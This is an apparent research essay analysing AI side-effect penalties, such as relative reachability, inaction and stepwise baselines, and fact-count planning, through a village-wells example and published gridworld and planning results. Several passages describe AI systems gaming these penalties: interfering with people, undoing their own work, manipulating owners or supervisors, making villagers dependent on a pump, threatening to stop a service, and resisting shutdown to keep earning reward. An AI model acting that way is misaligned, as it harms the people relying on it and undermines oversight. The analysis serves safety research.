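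The penalty also depends on which states the designer includes in the average. Suppose only one of a village's three wells works when the system arrives. If the average includes states in which the other two wells work, the penalty for ruining the last well is 1/8. If it includes only states the system could reach on arrival, the penalty is 1/2. A designer could use the second average to protect villages that already have few alternatives, but the penalty would still shrink as the system itself removed alternatives.

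The penalty also depends on how permanent the loss is. If the system gets only one attempt to clear a shaft, with an even chance of success, the penalty for the first well halves to 1/4. If it can keep trying until it succeeds, the undiscounted penalty falls to 0, as with the padlock, even if the villagers have no water from that well in the meantime.

The downward trend holds for relative reachability but not for every side-effect penalty. Empowerment, in a deterministic village like this one, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the system can reach, so each ruined well would reduce it by exactly one bit. Attainable utility with random goals gives a penalty that rises with each well. Suppose each of the eight configurations gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the system moves to the best one it can reach and stays there. The highest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so the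 system can expect about 0.89 per step with all eight configurations in reach, then 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50 after one, two and three wells are ruined. The three wells therefore reduce the expected reward by 0.09, 0.13 and 0.17 in turn.

The penalty rises here because a random goal usually has a worse substitute when there are fewer states to choose from. But a detailed world has so many substitutes that the penalty is very small. With ten features that the system can set freely, ruining the last well reduces the average by only about 0.0005. Under random rewards, the sundial also matters as much as a well, and a padlock that the system can remove in one step hardly affects the penalty.

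Two results hold regardless of the number of wells or how much other detail the model contains. Undiscounted relative reachability adds no penalty for locking people out if the system is certain to be able to let them back in. If ruin is permanent and the system's actions always work, no set of non-negative state weights can make the penalty for ruining a particular well higher when it is the last to be ruined than when it is the first.

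### Conditions for a loss to register

A lost human alternative raises the undiscounted penalty only under three conditions.

Removing an alternative raises the penalty only if the system's model represents the loss. If the model records only whether the village has water, having three wells and a pump is the same state as having only the pump, so there is no difference to penalize.

For the penalty to rise, the system must also have no sure way to undo the loss. Ruining a well meets this condition, but padlocking it doesn't, because the system can remove the padlock. With a discount, the condition is less strict, and the penalty grows with the time the system would need to restore the alternative.

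Finally, removing an alternative raises the penalty only if the baseline doesn't already include the loss. If the east well would have collapsed in the same step anyway, the system can't reach a village with an intact east well from the baseline either, so filling in the shaft adds no penalty. The penalty also leaves out the loss of anything that only people can do. Suppose the villagers know how to dig a fourth well but have no plans to dig one yet, and the system can neither dig one nor get them to do it. If the system destroys their tools, the penalty may include the tools but not the lost option of a fourth well, because the system could never have reached a village with four wells.

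## Which losses does the choice of baseline excuse?

A loss of human alternatives adds nothing to a side-effect penalty if the baseline already includes it, so the choice of baseline determines which losses are penalized. Designers have mostly used three baselines: the starting state, inaction from the start, and stepwise inaction.

### The starting state

With the *starting-state baseline*, every loss since the system was switched on counts against it, whoever caused the loss. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show what this leads to. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, moving one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Stepping onto the sushi's square takes the dish off the belt, but doesn't change how fast the agent can reach the goal.

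Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that includes it. This counts as a loss when measured from the starting state, so the agent gains by preventing the meal. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt under this baseline, but almost never under the other two. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. The unreachability penalty also gave the agent no reason to take the sushi, but only because, as in Box, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

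In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference* and say that a system has an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, it could still gain by departing from its default course of action. Their smallest example has two states, which could stand for a sound well and a well that the villagers have filled in. Suppose the villagers will fill in the well unless the system stops them, and the system earns a reward, without any baseline, for being able to complete future tasks. It then gains by stopping them unless tasks that need the filled-in well are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the sound one, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, they must be at least 100 times as likely.

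The same paper also reports results on the Sushi test with the future-task reward. The agent interfered in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

In the village, the starting-state baseline would give the system an incentive to stop people from retiring an alternative they no longer want. Suppose the east shaft is crumbling, and the villagers decide to fill it in before a child falls down it. The system then incurs the same penalty as if it had ruined the first well itself, both at that step and at every later one. It can avoid the penalty by hiding the villagers' shovels or by padlocking the cover, which would preserve the well but keep the villagers from using it.

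This baseline excuses few losses, but it can undercount the loss of alternatives that people gained by luck. Suppose that at the start the villagers had one chance in ten of ever striking water for a fourth well, and the system could not improve those odds. If they strike water and the system later destroys the well, the reachability of states with a working fourth well is 0 now and 0.1 in the baseline. The loss therefore counts a tenth as much as it would for a well that existed at the start.

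### Inaction from the start

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the system had done nothing since it started. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the system has no reason to take it away. It also has no reason to stop villagers from filling in the east well if they would have done so anyway.

This baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues showed in a second conveyor-belt test called Vase. A vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in the baseline, and states with a broken vase take slightly longer to reach while it is whole, so the agent incurred a small penalty until the vase broke. Undoing one's own work like this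 is called *offsetting*. Versions that counted gains as well as losses also led to offsetting. The undiscounted version that counts only losses did not, because an agent with a whole vase can still reach every state with a broken one.

The equivalent in the village is a system that earns a one-off reward for propping up a well that is about to collapse. The well collapses in the baseline, so any of the penalties that failed the Vase test would give the system a reason to knock out the props once it had the reward. Doing so would lower its penalty, even though the villagers would lose the well.

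A penalty measured against the inaction baseline also counts people's reactions to what the system does. One thought experiment in Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* involves a system that paints a car pink. The owner notices and posts about it online, which changes many computers and many people's minds in ways that are hard to reverse. None of that would have happened if the system had done nothing, so the penalty gives the system a reason to trick the owner into not noticing the new colour.

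Because of the same feature, the penalty counts the loss of alternatives that people give up of their own accord. Suppose the villagers used to clear silt from the wells every spring. They stop once the pump is running, and after some years all three shafts collapse for good. The system never touched a well, but in the baseline there is no pump and the villagers still clear the silt, so the undiscounted penalty is 7/8 on every step. The penalty would be the same if the system had filled in the shafts itself, which would leave the villagers just as dependent on the pump.

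The system's ways of avoiding that penalty are harder to approve of. It could clear the silt itself, or run the pump for only part of the week so that people keep using the wells. It could also make the pump water taste bad, or forbid some families to use it. The penalty is equally low for all of these as long as the wells survive.

The post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* objects that people have a right to change their minds in response to what a system does, and works out a way to leave their reactions out of the penalty. But a system could then do damage through people, for example by telling the villagers that the wells are poisoned and letting them fill in the shafts. The post concludes that impact measures may face a basic trade-off here, and asks how a formula without value judgements could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their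 own reasons. A commenter doubted that counting reactions would lead a system to keep people from changing, since that is itself a large effect, and thought it might discourage undue influence instead. The abandoned wells are a difficult case for either side, because the villagers chose freely and nobody deceived them, yet they have lost the ability to refuse the pump.

Filan found the trade-off less strict in practice. On Filan's reading, most published methods would keep a system from interfering with the sushi and from manipulating people into causing damage. They failed a related test, in which a system expects a far-reaching task the next day and manipulates its supervisor into assigning a smaller one. Filan based these judgements on reading the definitions rather than running agents, and later said on AXRP that one such judgement was wrong.

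The penalty also depends on what would actually have happened without the system. Another comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out that if an AI system did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design didn't work and try a different one. If the pump had never started, the village might have bought one from somebody else and let the wells collapse anyway. In that case, the penalty for the abandoned wells drops from 7/8 to 0 because the baseline already includes their loss, even though the villagers are just as dependent on this system.

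Chance makes the comparison harder still. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room that a person enters 10% of the time, knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person enters, and should not break the vase itself when no one does, so its actions should be compared with what would have happened on that occasion rather than with an average. Under an averaged baseline, ruining a well that had a 90% chance of collapsing by now incurs only a tenth of the full penalty, even if the well would in fact have stood. In a simulation, a designer can rerun the same random events without the system, but the paper offers no way to do that in the real world.

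### Stepwise inaction

The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which the well calculations used, restarts from the latest step, so each act is penalised only once. After the agent takes the vase off the belt, the next baseline includes an unbroken vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline passed both conveyor-belt tests with every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried, and they favoured it at the time.

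Used alone, it misses anything that takes time. If the system drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground its breaking is what would happen anyway. Designers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which are simulations of what follows if the system does nothing from now on. One simulation begins from the actual state and one from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state, such as its reachability score, with an average over the simulation:

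rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × Σ over k of γ^k × V(state after k steps of inaction from s)

The weights γ^k shrink with time and add up to 1 when multiplied by 1 − γ. If an act will ruin a well k steps later, the states with that well intact keep their full value for k steps and have none afterwards. The loss is therefore γ^k, instead of the 1 it would be if the act ruined the well immediately.

That discount shrinks the penalty for alternatives that decay slowly. Suppose each step is a day, γ is 0.99, and the system moves a drain so that silt runs towards the east well. If the well becomes unusable after ten days, moving the drain incurs 90% of the penalty for ruining the well outright. The figure falls to 2.6% if it takes a year and to less than 0.1% if it takes two. Turner and colleagues' version compares the two simulations at a single later step, so a well that fails after that step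 adds nothing to the penalty.

Rollouts also leave a gap that no choice of γ closes. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. Under the stepwise baseline, the events run like this:

1. The agent opens the door. The rollout from the new state contains a broken vase and the rollout from the baseline doesn't, so the agent incurs a penalty for the vase.
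2. The agent is outside and the door is open. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so the baseline contains one too.
3. The agent walks on without closing the door and incurs no further penalty. Closing it would not have refunded the earlier one.

The penalty is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the agent leaves the door open. Krakovna told AXRP that the penalty would even penalize the agent for closing it. In the inaction baseline the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

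The drain in the village works the same way. Once the system has moved the drain, the well will silt up by default, and the system has no reason to move the drain back during the year when doing so would still save the well. In Filan's example, a system has almost finished building a nuclear plant, which will soon start up and emit radiation unless the system adds the safety features. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to add them. Filan concludes more generally that such a system would not prevent harm that it discovers only after taking the action that causes it.

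In the case of the wells that villagers abandon, assume the pump stops whenever the system does nothing. On most days, one more day of pumping makes no difference to the wells, because if the pump stopped tomorrow the villagers would go back and clear the silt. A system with a perfect model incurs nearly the whole penalty for pumping on the last day when stopping would still save the wells. If its model always places that day a little too late, the system never incurs the penalty. Until the wells are past saving, it expects to have more time, and after that they would collapse even if it did nothing, so the baseline already includes their loss.

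### Stopping a service that people rely on

Suppose the wells are gone and the system stops pumping. Under the stepwise baseline, its action is identical to the baseline action, so both lead to the same state and the same simulations from that state. The penalty is therefore 0 under any measure of deviation and any β, although the village has no water. A system that threatened to stop pumping unless the villagers met some demand could carry out the threat without penalty.

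The more the villagers depend on the system, the less the penalty protects everything else they have. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the system can spill the coffee without penalty. Now suppose the pump waters an orchard whose trees would die after ten days without water, and the system could fell them to make room for a pipe. While the villagers had wells, they could have kept the trees alive without the pump, so felling them would have incurred the full penalty. With the wells gone, the trees die after ten days in the baseline. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for felling them falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of what it was.

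Inaction from the start is a better baseline here if the wells were still usable when the system arrived. The villagers still draw from them in that baseline, so the penalty rises if the stoppage drives people out of the village. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline is also unsafe if the system takes over something already in motion, such as a car. If the system inherited the pump from a human operator after the wells were no longer usable, inaction from the start would leave the village without water from the first day.

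Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues disagree, saying it should show what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the penalty leaves out harm the agent didn't cause. Their view is reasonable for a system that has just arrived, but much weaker for one whose pump led the villagers to give up their wells, because that system helped make its own inaction harmful. A designer could make "keep the pump running" the default, just as a driving system could use "follow the road", so that stopping would count as a deviation. But somebody would have to notice that people had come to rely on the service, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

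Rollouts can also discourage a system from looking after alternatives, because they simulate a future in which the system never acts again. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without allowing for the landing. If repairing a well means removing its lining for a day, the rollout shows the shaft caving in. The system incurs roughly the penalty for wrecking the well, and installing the new lining does nothing to offset that penalty.

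### Delayed harm against offsetting

By 2020, Krakovna had stopped favouring the stepwise baseline. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, since each undoes something the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by whether the effect was part of the point of the task. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the vase off the belt, because the designer wanted it rescued. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while a baseline of inaction from the start allows both. A designer therefore has to choose between leaving some delayed harm in place and risking that the system undoes its own good work.

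They recommended using inaction from the start as the baseline and changing the task reward. The designer rewards the system for every step on which the vase is whole, rather than once for taking it off the belt, so the system loses more than it gains by breaking the vase. The system that propped up the well would likewise receive its reward only while the well stood.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the system from undoing its task may also make it accept other side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state. And a system that keeps earning reward after its task is done has a reason to avoid being shut down. The pump clearly illustrates the second objection, since the task of supplying water never ends. Filan raised a related problem with Krakovna on AXRP: if a system invents a cure for cancer, the benefits lie in everything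 people do with their longer lives, and no designer can write all of that into a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* also criticizes the stepwise baseline. It argues that this baseline gives a system different preferences from its future self, so the system would give up reward to restrict its later choices. Other parties could exploit this to extract reward from the system without giving it anything useful.

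Krakovna said on AXRP that when a system acts continuously, inaction from the start becomes a less relevant baseline over time, because the world in which the system never acted drifts further from the real one. One fix is to restart the baseline whenever the system completes part of its task, which Krakovna considered ad hoc. Each restart would also remove earlier losses from the comparison. If the baseline restarts every January, a well that collapsed in December is missing from the new baseline, so later comparisons don't count its loss.

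In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise in which the system plans over a fixed window and compares its plan with doing nothing for the same period. It would then close the door on its way to the shop. They accept some offsetting within the window but worry about undoing changes made long ago, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. In the village, the length of the window would be hard to choose. A one-month window would miss a well that takes two years to silt up. A twenty-year window would catch it, but by then families may have built houses that only the pump can supply, and a penalty that counts gains or delays would give the system a reason to take the pump away.

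## Do plans that change less of the world also spare other agents' goals and plans?

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) suggests that changing less of the world spares other agents only a little. In its ten small planning problems, plans that changed as few facts as possible changed 35% fewer facts than ordinary plans, but broke only 17.5% fewer of the other agents' plans. The study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether penalizing change protects people's alternatives, although none of its agents are people.

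### Changed facts, lost goals and broken plans

The study uses *symbolic planning*, where a state is a list of the facts that are true, such as "the truck is in cell 4" or "the east well is open". An agent can take an action only if certain facts hold, and the action then adds some facts to the list and deletes others. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes every fact in the agent's goal true. The setup has no rewards and no randomness.

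Several agents share the environment, each with its own set of actions. The acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then one agent tries to do something else. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who each cook alone in a shared kitchen and should leave it usable for whoever comes next.

They count three kinds of side effect:

- A *changed fact* (they call it a fluent side effect) is a fact that the plan makes true or false although the goal didn't require it.
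- A *goal side effect* is a goal that another agent could achieve by its own actions before the plan but can't achieve by them afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* is a goal that another agent could achieve by following a particular policy, and that the same policy no longer achieves.

When an agent can no longer reach a goal, every policy that used to reach it also fails. But if the agent had two routes to the goal and loses only one, it can still reach the goal, so the loss is a policy side effect and not a goal side effect.

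Suppose a villager has one plan for drawing water from each of the three wells. Filling in any well changes one fact and breaks one plan, and filling in the last open well also makes the villager's goal of getting water unreachable. The counts are the same for padlocking a well, because the villager can't unlock it, even though the system could.

Klassen and colleagues make the same point with a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still use the object later, so a measure of its own abilities records no loss, but a shorter agent can't reach it.

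Being able to achieve a goal by one's own actions is not quite the same as having an alternative. The definition assumes that the system does nothing further. If the system leaves the pump running with an open tap, a villager can still get water, so the goal counts as achievable even when every well is gone and the system could turn the pump off the next day. The definition also ignores effort, so a well ten kilometres away counts the same as one next door. Klassen and colleagues suggest a variant that would count it as a harm if reaching the goal takes more effort.

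To count lost goals, somebody has to list the goals in advance and pair each with the agent who might pursue it. The score is then:

goal score = Σ over listed goals of weight × (1 if the agent can no longer achieve the goal, otherwise 0)

A goal's weight can be the probability that the next agent will pursue it. A plan with the lowest score then gives the next agent the best chance of being able to achieve its goal. The weight can also express how important it is to keep the goal open, even if nobody is likely to choose it. This second use is better for registering the loss of alternatives, because a villager may be better off having the west well even if they never need it. In the experiments, every weight was 1.

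### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

In the study's main example, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals and breaks all three of their plans.

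In Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, the truck can clean up to three of the cells it has contaminated. Keeping all three goals reachable would require cleaning four, so at least one goal becomes unreachable. One choice of cells lets the beaver reach both the tree and the wood but leaves the raccoon unable to reach the fountain. Another lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different path than planned.

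Each choice loses one goal, so the goal scores are equal. Helping only the beaver gets a better policy score because it breaks one plan, while helping both animals breaks two.

Whether the two choices are equally good depends on why the beaver wants the tree and the wood. If it could build a dam with either, helping both animals leaves each with what it needs, while helping only the beaver leaves the raccoon with nothing. A designer could list "the beaver reaches the tree or the wood" as a single goal, just as "some well is intact" covered several configurations of wells. Helping both animals would then lose no goals, and helping only the beaver would lose one.

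The study's general definition allows this, because a goal can be any set of states. Its working planner accepts a goal only as a list of facts that must all be true, so the designer would first have to add a fact such as "the beaver has timber".

### How the planner minimizes each count

Klassen and colleagues rewrote each problem so that an existing planner, which looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, would minimize side effects. They assigned no penalty to the acting agent's own actions. Once the agent has reached its goal, a special action ends its turn, and the planner must then work through a checklist.

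The checklist for minimizing changed facts contains every fact that isn't part of the goal. Checking off an unchanged fact adds no penalty, and checking off a changed one adds a penalty of 1. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty therefore changes the fewest facts.

When the aim is to minimize broken plans, the checklist contains the other agents' plans. For each plan, the method works backwards from the goal to find what must be true for the last step to succeed, then for the last two steps, and so on. If any of those conditions holds when the acting agent has finished, the plan still works and the planner can check it off without penalty. Otherwise, checking it off adds that plan's weight to the penalty. This version is a little lenient because it lets an agent skip early steps that are no longer necessary, whereas the preliminary report required exactly the same sequence of actions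 to work.

To check for lost goals, the planner saves a copy of the world at the end of the acting agent's turn. It then solves a separate problem for each listed goal, restoring that copy and looking for a way for the relevant agent to reach the goal with its own actions. It adds the goal's weight to the plan's penalty only if it finds no way to reach the goal.

Since the planner isn't penalized for ordinary actions, it will take a detour of any length to save a single fact, plan or goal. With a side-effect penalty of weight β, a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. The experiments show how much harm an agent can avoid when extra effort doesn't matter.

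Klassen and colleagues also warn that somebody could use these techniques to find plans that deliberately restrict what others can do. In the village, such a planner could look for the wells whose closure would leave people most dependent on the pump.

### Results on ten problems

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* describes the three standard planning domains used for all the problems except the wildlife example. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers; in floortile, robots paint patterns on floor tiles; and in storage, hoists move crates from containers to depots. One aircraft, robot or hoist acts first, and the listed goals and plans are ones that agents might pursue afterwards.

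The table omits two storage problems that only add irrelevant objects to storage-c. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary planning and the second is for the plan that changes the fewest facts. The third number, if there is one, is for the plan that directly minimizes that column's count.

| Problem | Changed facts | Broken plans | Plans listed | Lost goals | Goals listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
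| wildlife | 17 / 13 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 3 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 3 |
| zenotravel-a | 7 / 5 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 |
| zenotravel-b | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 |
| zenotravel-c | 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 |
| floortile-a | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 / 0 | 4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 2 |
| floortile-b | 5 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 0 | 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 |
| floortile-c | 5 / 1 | 8 / 5 / 1 | 8 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 4 |
| storage-a | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 6 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 |
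| storage-b | 8 / 5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 |
| storage-c | 14 / 10 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 7 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **77 / 50** | **40 / 33 / 11** | **52** | **6 / 4 / 1** | **27** |

Minimizing changed facts reduced their total from 77 to 50, with a drop in eight of the ten problems. The total number of broken plans fell from 40 to 33, with a drop in only four problems.

Ordinary planning broke 40 of the other agents' 52 plans. Planning to break as few as possible still broke 11, so 29 of the 40 were avoidable. Minimizing changed facts saved 7 of those 29, or about a quarter.

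Storage-a is the clearest example. The ordinary plan changed as few facts as possible, yet it broke five of the six plans other agents might have followed. Another plan would have spared all six. A planner that only counts changed facts would not favor that plan, and would reject it if it changed even one more fact.

In the wildlife problem, the truck changed 13 facts instead of 17 but still cut the animals off from all three goals. An oily cell counts the same wherever it is, so the truck had no reason to clean the cells that would have reopened a path.

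Lost goals fell from 6 to 4, a drop too small to show much. Ordinary planning lost no goals in seven of the ten problems, so there were few to save. Changing fewer facts saved one goal in floortile-c and two in storage-c, but it lost one in floortile-a, where ordinary planning had lost none. Minimizing lost goals directly left only one lost, the goal in the wildlife problem that the truck couldn't save with three cleaned cells.

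The plan that lost a goal in floortile-a changed two facts instead of six. Klassen and colleagues don't explain the loss, but the domain's rules suggest how it could happen. No robot can stand on a painted tile. A robot that returns to its starting tile after painting changes fewer facts than one that stops somewhere else. But if the fresh paint has blocked every other route, the robot may be blocking the only gap left.

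Avoiding side effects also took much more computing time than ordinary planning, which took 4.4 seconds in total for the ten problems. Minimizing changed facts took 183 seconds, minimizing broken plans 141 and minimizing lost goals 429, including the time to rewrite the problems.

Minimizing lost goals can be faster than minimizing changed facts. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in storage-c by adding irrelevant duplicates, the time to minimize changed facts rose from 8 seconds to 213, while the time to minimize lost goals rose from 17 to 102. Some of that difference may come from the software, since the goal version needed a different planner.

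### How far the results reach

Klassen and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions from these numbers because so much depends on the domain, and that the modest benefit of changing fewer facts "may be anecdotal". They chose domains where agents can seriously interfere with one another, so ordinary tasks may break fewer plans. The ten problems also come from only four domains.

The table also includes scores for only one plan per method for each problem. Several plans may tie for the fewest changed facts but affect other agents differently, so another planner might have returned one that broke more or fewer of those agents' plans. The study also doesn't report how many facts the goal-protecting plans changed, so it can't show whether sparing other agents requires more changes or just different ones.

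All three counts measure only what the next agent can do once the acting agent has finished. They don't cover agents who act at the same time, or a sequence of goals that people pursue over several years. They also leave out harm that ends before the plan does. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of somebody who leaves the house open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning. Similarly, a system could padlock every well for a month and unlock them all just before finishing, without raising any of the counts. The method also depends on a description of the world detailed enough to record the harm.

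Counting changed facts is much simpler than measuring relative reachability. The count compares the final state with the starting state and gives reversible and permanent changes the same weight. If a hoist leaves a crate in a doorway, the count includes the crate's new position, but relative reachability would record little or no loss because the hoist can move the crate again. Where agents mostly obstruct each other in reversible ways, relative reachability would therefore probably protect them even less than the fact count did. This prediction comes from the formula, since Klassen and colleagues didn't include relative reachability in their experiments.

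### Later work

In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) tried to minimize the number of facts their plans changed on a much larger set of 1,847 planning tasks, but they didn't measure effects on other agents. They also took the cost of each plan's actions into account, which Klassen and colleagues had ignored. On most of the tasks they could solve and compare, the lowest-cost plan changed as few facts as the plans designed to minimize changes.

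With an exact count and a heavy weight on changes, 37% of plans changed fewer facts than the lowest-cost plan did, but the planner could solve only 123 tasks in that form. In one satellite task, raising the plan's cost from 9 to 12 reduced the changes from 8 to 3. For most tasks, however, a penalty on changed facts would give the system no reason to depart from its ordinary plan, which can still break nearly everything that others had intended to do, as in storage-a.

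People can also lose the use of an alternative that remains physically available. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea of a side effect to what other agents know and believe. If a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, a person may no longer know where the cups are. The goal of fetching a cup is still achievable by the 2022 definition, because some sequence of the person's actions would succeed.

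In *Courteous Anticipation*, Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026) studied robots that share a building over a long series of tasks. In their simulations, a "myopic" robot finishes its current task with as little effort as possible. A "selfish" robot also considers how much effort its own next task is likely to take, and a "courteous" robot considers the next task of every robot. Of the three, the selfish robot is most like one with Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward, since both consider only what they may have to do later themselves.

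One simulation is set in a restaurant where only the cook can use the stove, only the cleaner can wash dishes and only the server can serve meals. When a myopic or selfish cleaner clears a table, it leaves the dirty bowl on a shared surface. The cleaner can wash the bowl at any time, so its own abilities hardly change, but the cook and the server can't use the bowl without asking for help, like villagers whose well the system has padlocked. A courteous cleaner washes the bowl immediately.

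With all three robots present, the average task took 377 seconds for myopic robots, 321 for selfish ones and 299 for courteous ones. Compared with myopic planning, selfish planning saved 56 seconds per task and courteous planning saved 78. These averages include the planning robot's own later tasks, so they don't show how much the other robots gained, and the saving from selfish planning isn't clear evidence for measures based on a system's own abilities.

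Talukder and colleagues also varied how much time each request for help added. When requests added no time, selfish and courteous robots averaged 244 and 246 seconds per task. When each request added 300 seconds, the averages rose to 399 and 352, an increase of 64% for selfish robots and 43% for courteous ones, compared with 67% for myopic robots. Talukder and colleagues conclude that selfish robots cause avoidable requests for help just as often as myopic ones. In Emerson's terms, planning only for its own future did little to stop a robot from making the others dependent on it. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the rise in average time, not from a count of requests.

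## Which losses does a coarse description of the world hide?

A side-effect penalty can't register a loss that the AI system's description of the world doesn't record. No description records everything, so how well the penalty protects people depends on what the description leaves out.

### Summary states

A *coarse description* is a rule f that gives each detailed state x a summary f(x), where many detailed states can share one summary. The system then calculates relative reachability from the summaries alone:

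d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max(R(f(baseline); s) − R(f(actual); s), 0)

S is now the set of summary states. When the actual state and the baseline have the same summary, the two reachability scores are equal for every s, so the penalty is 0 whatever the weight β. Simulating later steps doesn't change this, because both simulations start from the same summary.

The next table shows original hand calculations of the penalties for the village. They assume, as before, that ruin is permanent, the system's actions always work and reachability is undiscounted.

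| What the description records | Summary states | First well | Second well | Third well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which wells are intact | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| How many wells are intact | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Whether some well is intact | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Whether water is available | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether water is available, and whether it is available without the pump | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

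If the description records only whether at least one well is intact, ruining the first or second well does not change it. Once the third is ruined, the system can reach only one of the two states the description distinguishes, so the penalty is 1/2.

If the description records only whether water is available, the penalty is 0 all three times, because the pump also makes water available. The penalty would stay at 0 even if the system then switched off the pump, since the system could switch it back on.

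"Water is available" describes the village by function. It records whether people get something, but not how. A designer who starts from what people need will probably write descriptions like this, and they do register when somebody goes thirsty. But people's alternatives are, by definition, other ways of getting the same thing, and a description by function doesn't distinguish between them. It therefore hides the loss of every alternative as long as the system's own service continues. In Emerson's theory, people's dependence on the pump varies with how easily they can get water elsewhere, which this description leaves out.

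The last row of the table adds that missing fact, and losing the last well then raises the penalty. But someone has to think to add it and know which sources the system controls.

Leaving out detail can also help. If the description records only the number of intact wells, the penalty for losing the last well is 1/4, twice the penalty under the full description. This works because the villagers mostly care how many wells they have, though a family living beside the east well might also care which ones remain.

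A coarse description also affects planning. A system whose model contains only "some well is intact" can't tell whether the next well it ruins will be the last. Suppose it keeps no count and always treats one, two and three intact wells as equally likely. Each time it considers ruining one, the expected penalty is a third of 1/2, or 1/6, which is 5 points with β at 30. If each ruined well earns 10 points, the system will ruin all three. A system that tracked the number would stop after two, because ruining the third would incur a 15-point penalty.

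A coarse description can also leave out a padlock on a well. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for padlocking it was about 0.005 under the full description, but falls to 0 if the description records only whether the shafts are sound.

Lindner and colleagues give an industrial example of the same problem. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste, most of it toxic, and another produces more waste, all of it harmless. The system will choose the toxic reaction, because a description by mass doesn't distinguish a kilogram of poison from a kilogram of oxygen. Changing β can't fix this, because a high value makes the system shut the plant down and a lower one risks letting it release the poison.

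### Why every description is coarse

Any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the level of atoms. Naiff and Goel conclude that a meaningful measure of impact must depend on which changes people care about.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned this into a formal proposal. The designer chooses a long list of variables, and two worlds count as equivalent if every variable has the same value in both. For each combination of values, the system compares the probability of that combination if somebody switches the system on with its probability if nobody ever does. The penalty is the largest difference found for any combination.

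Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that no system can gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their examples are unrelated to the system's task and include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. This approach may work against a system that reorganizes the planet, but a system that gains power over one village by padlocking three wells need not disturb anything in Dhaka or Shanghai.

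They also advise against variables that depend too directly on whether the system is on. The system's electricity use would always differ between on and off, so they would record the whole county's use, where the system's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. By the same reasoning, a designer might record how much water the whole district draws, which stays the same when the villagers switch from the wells to the pump.

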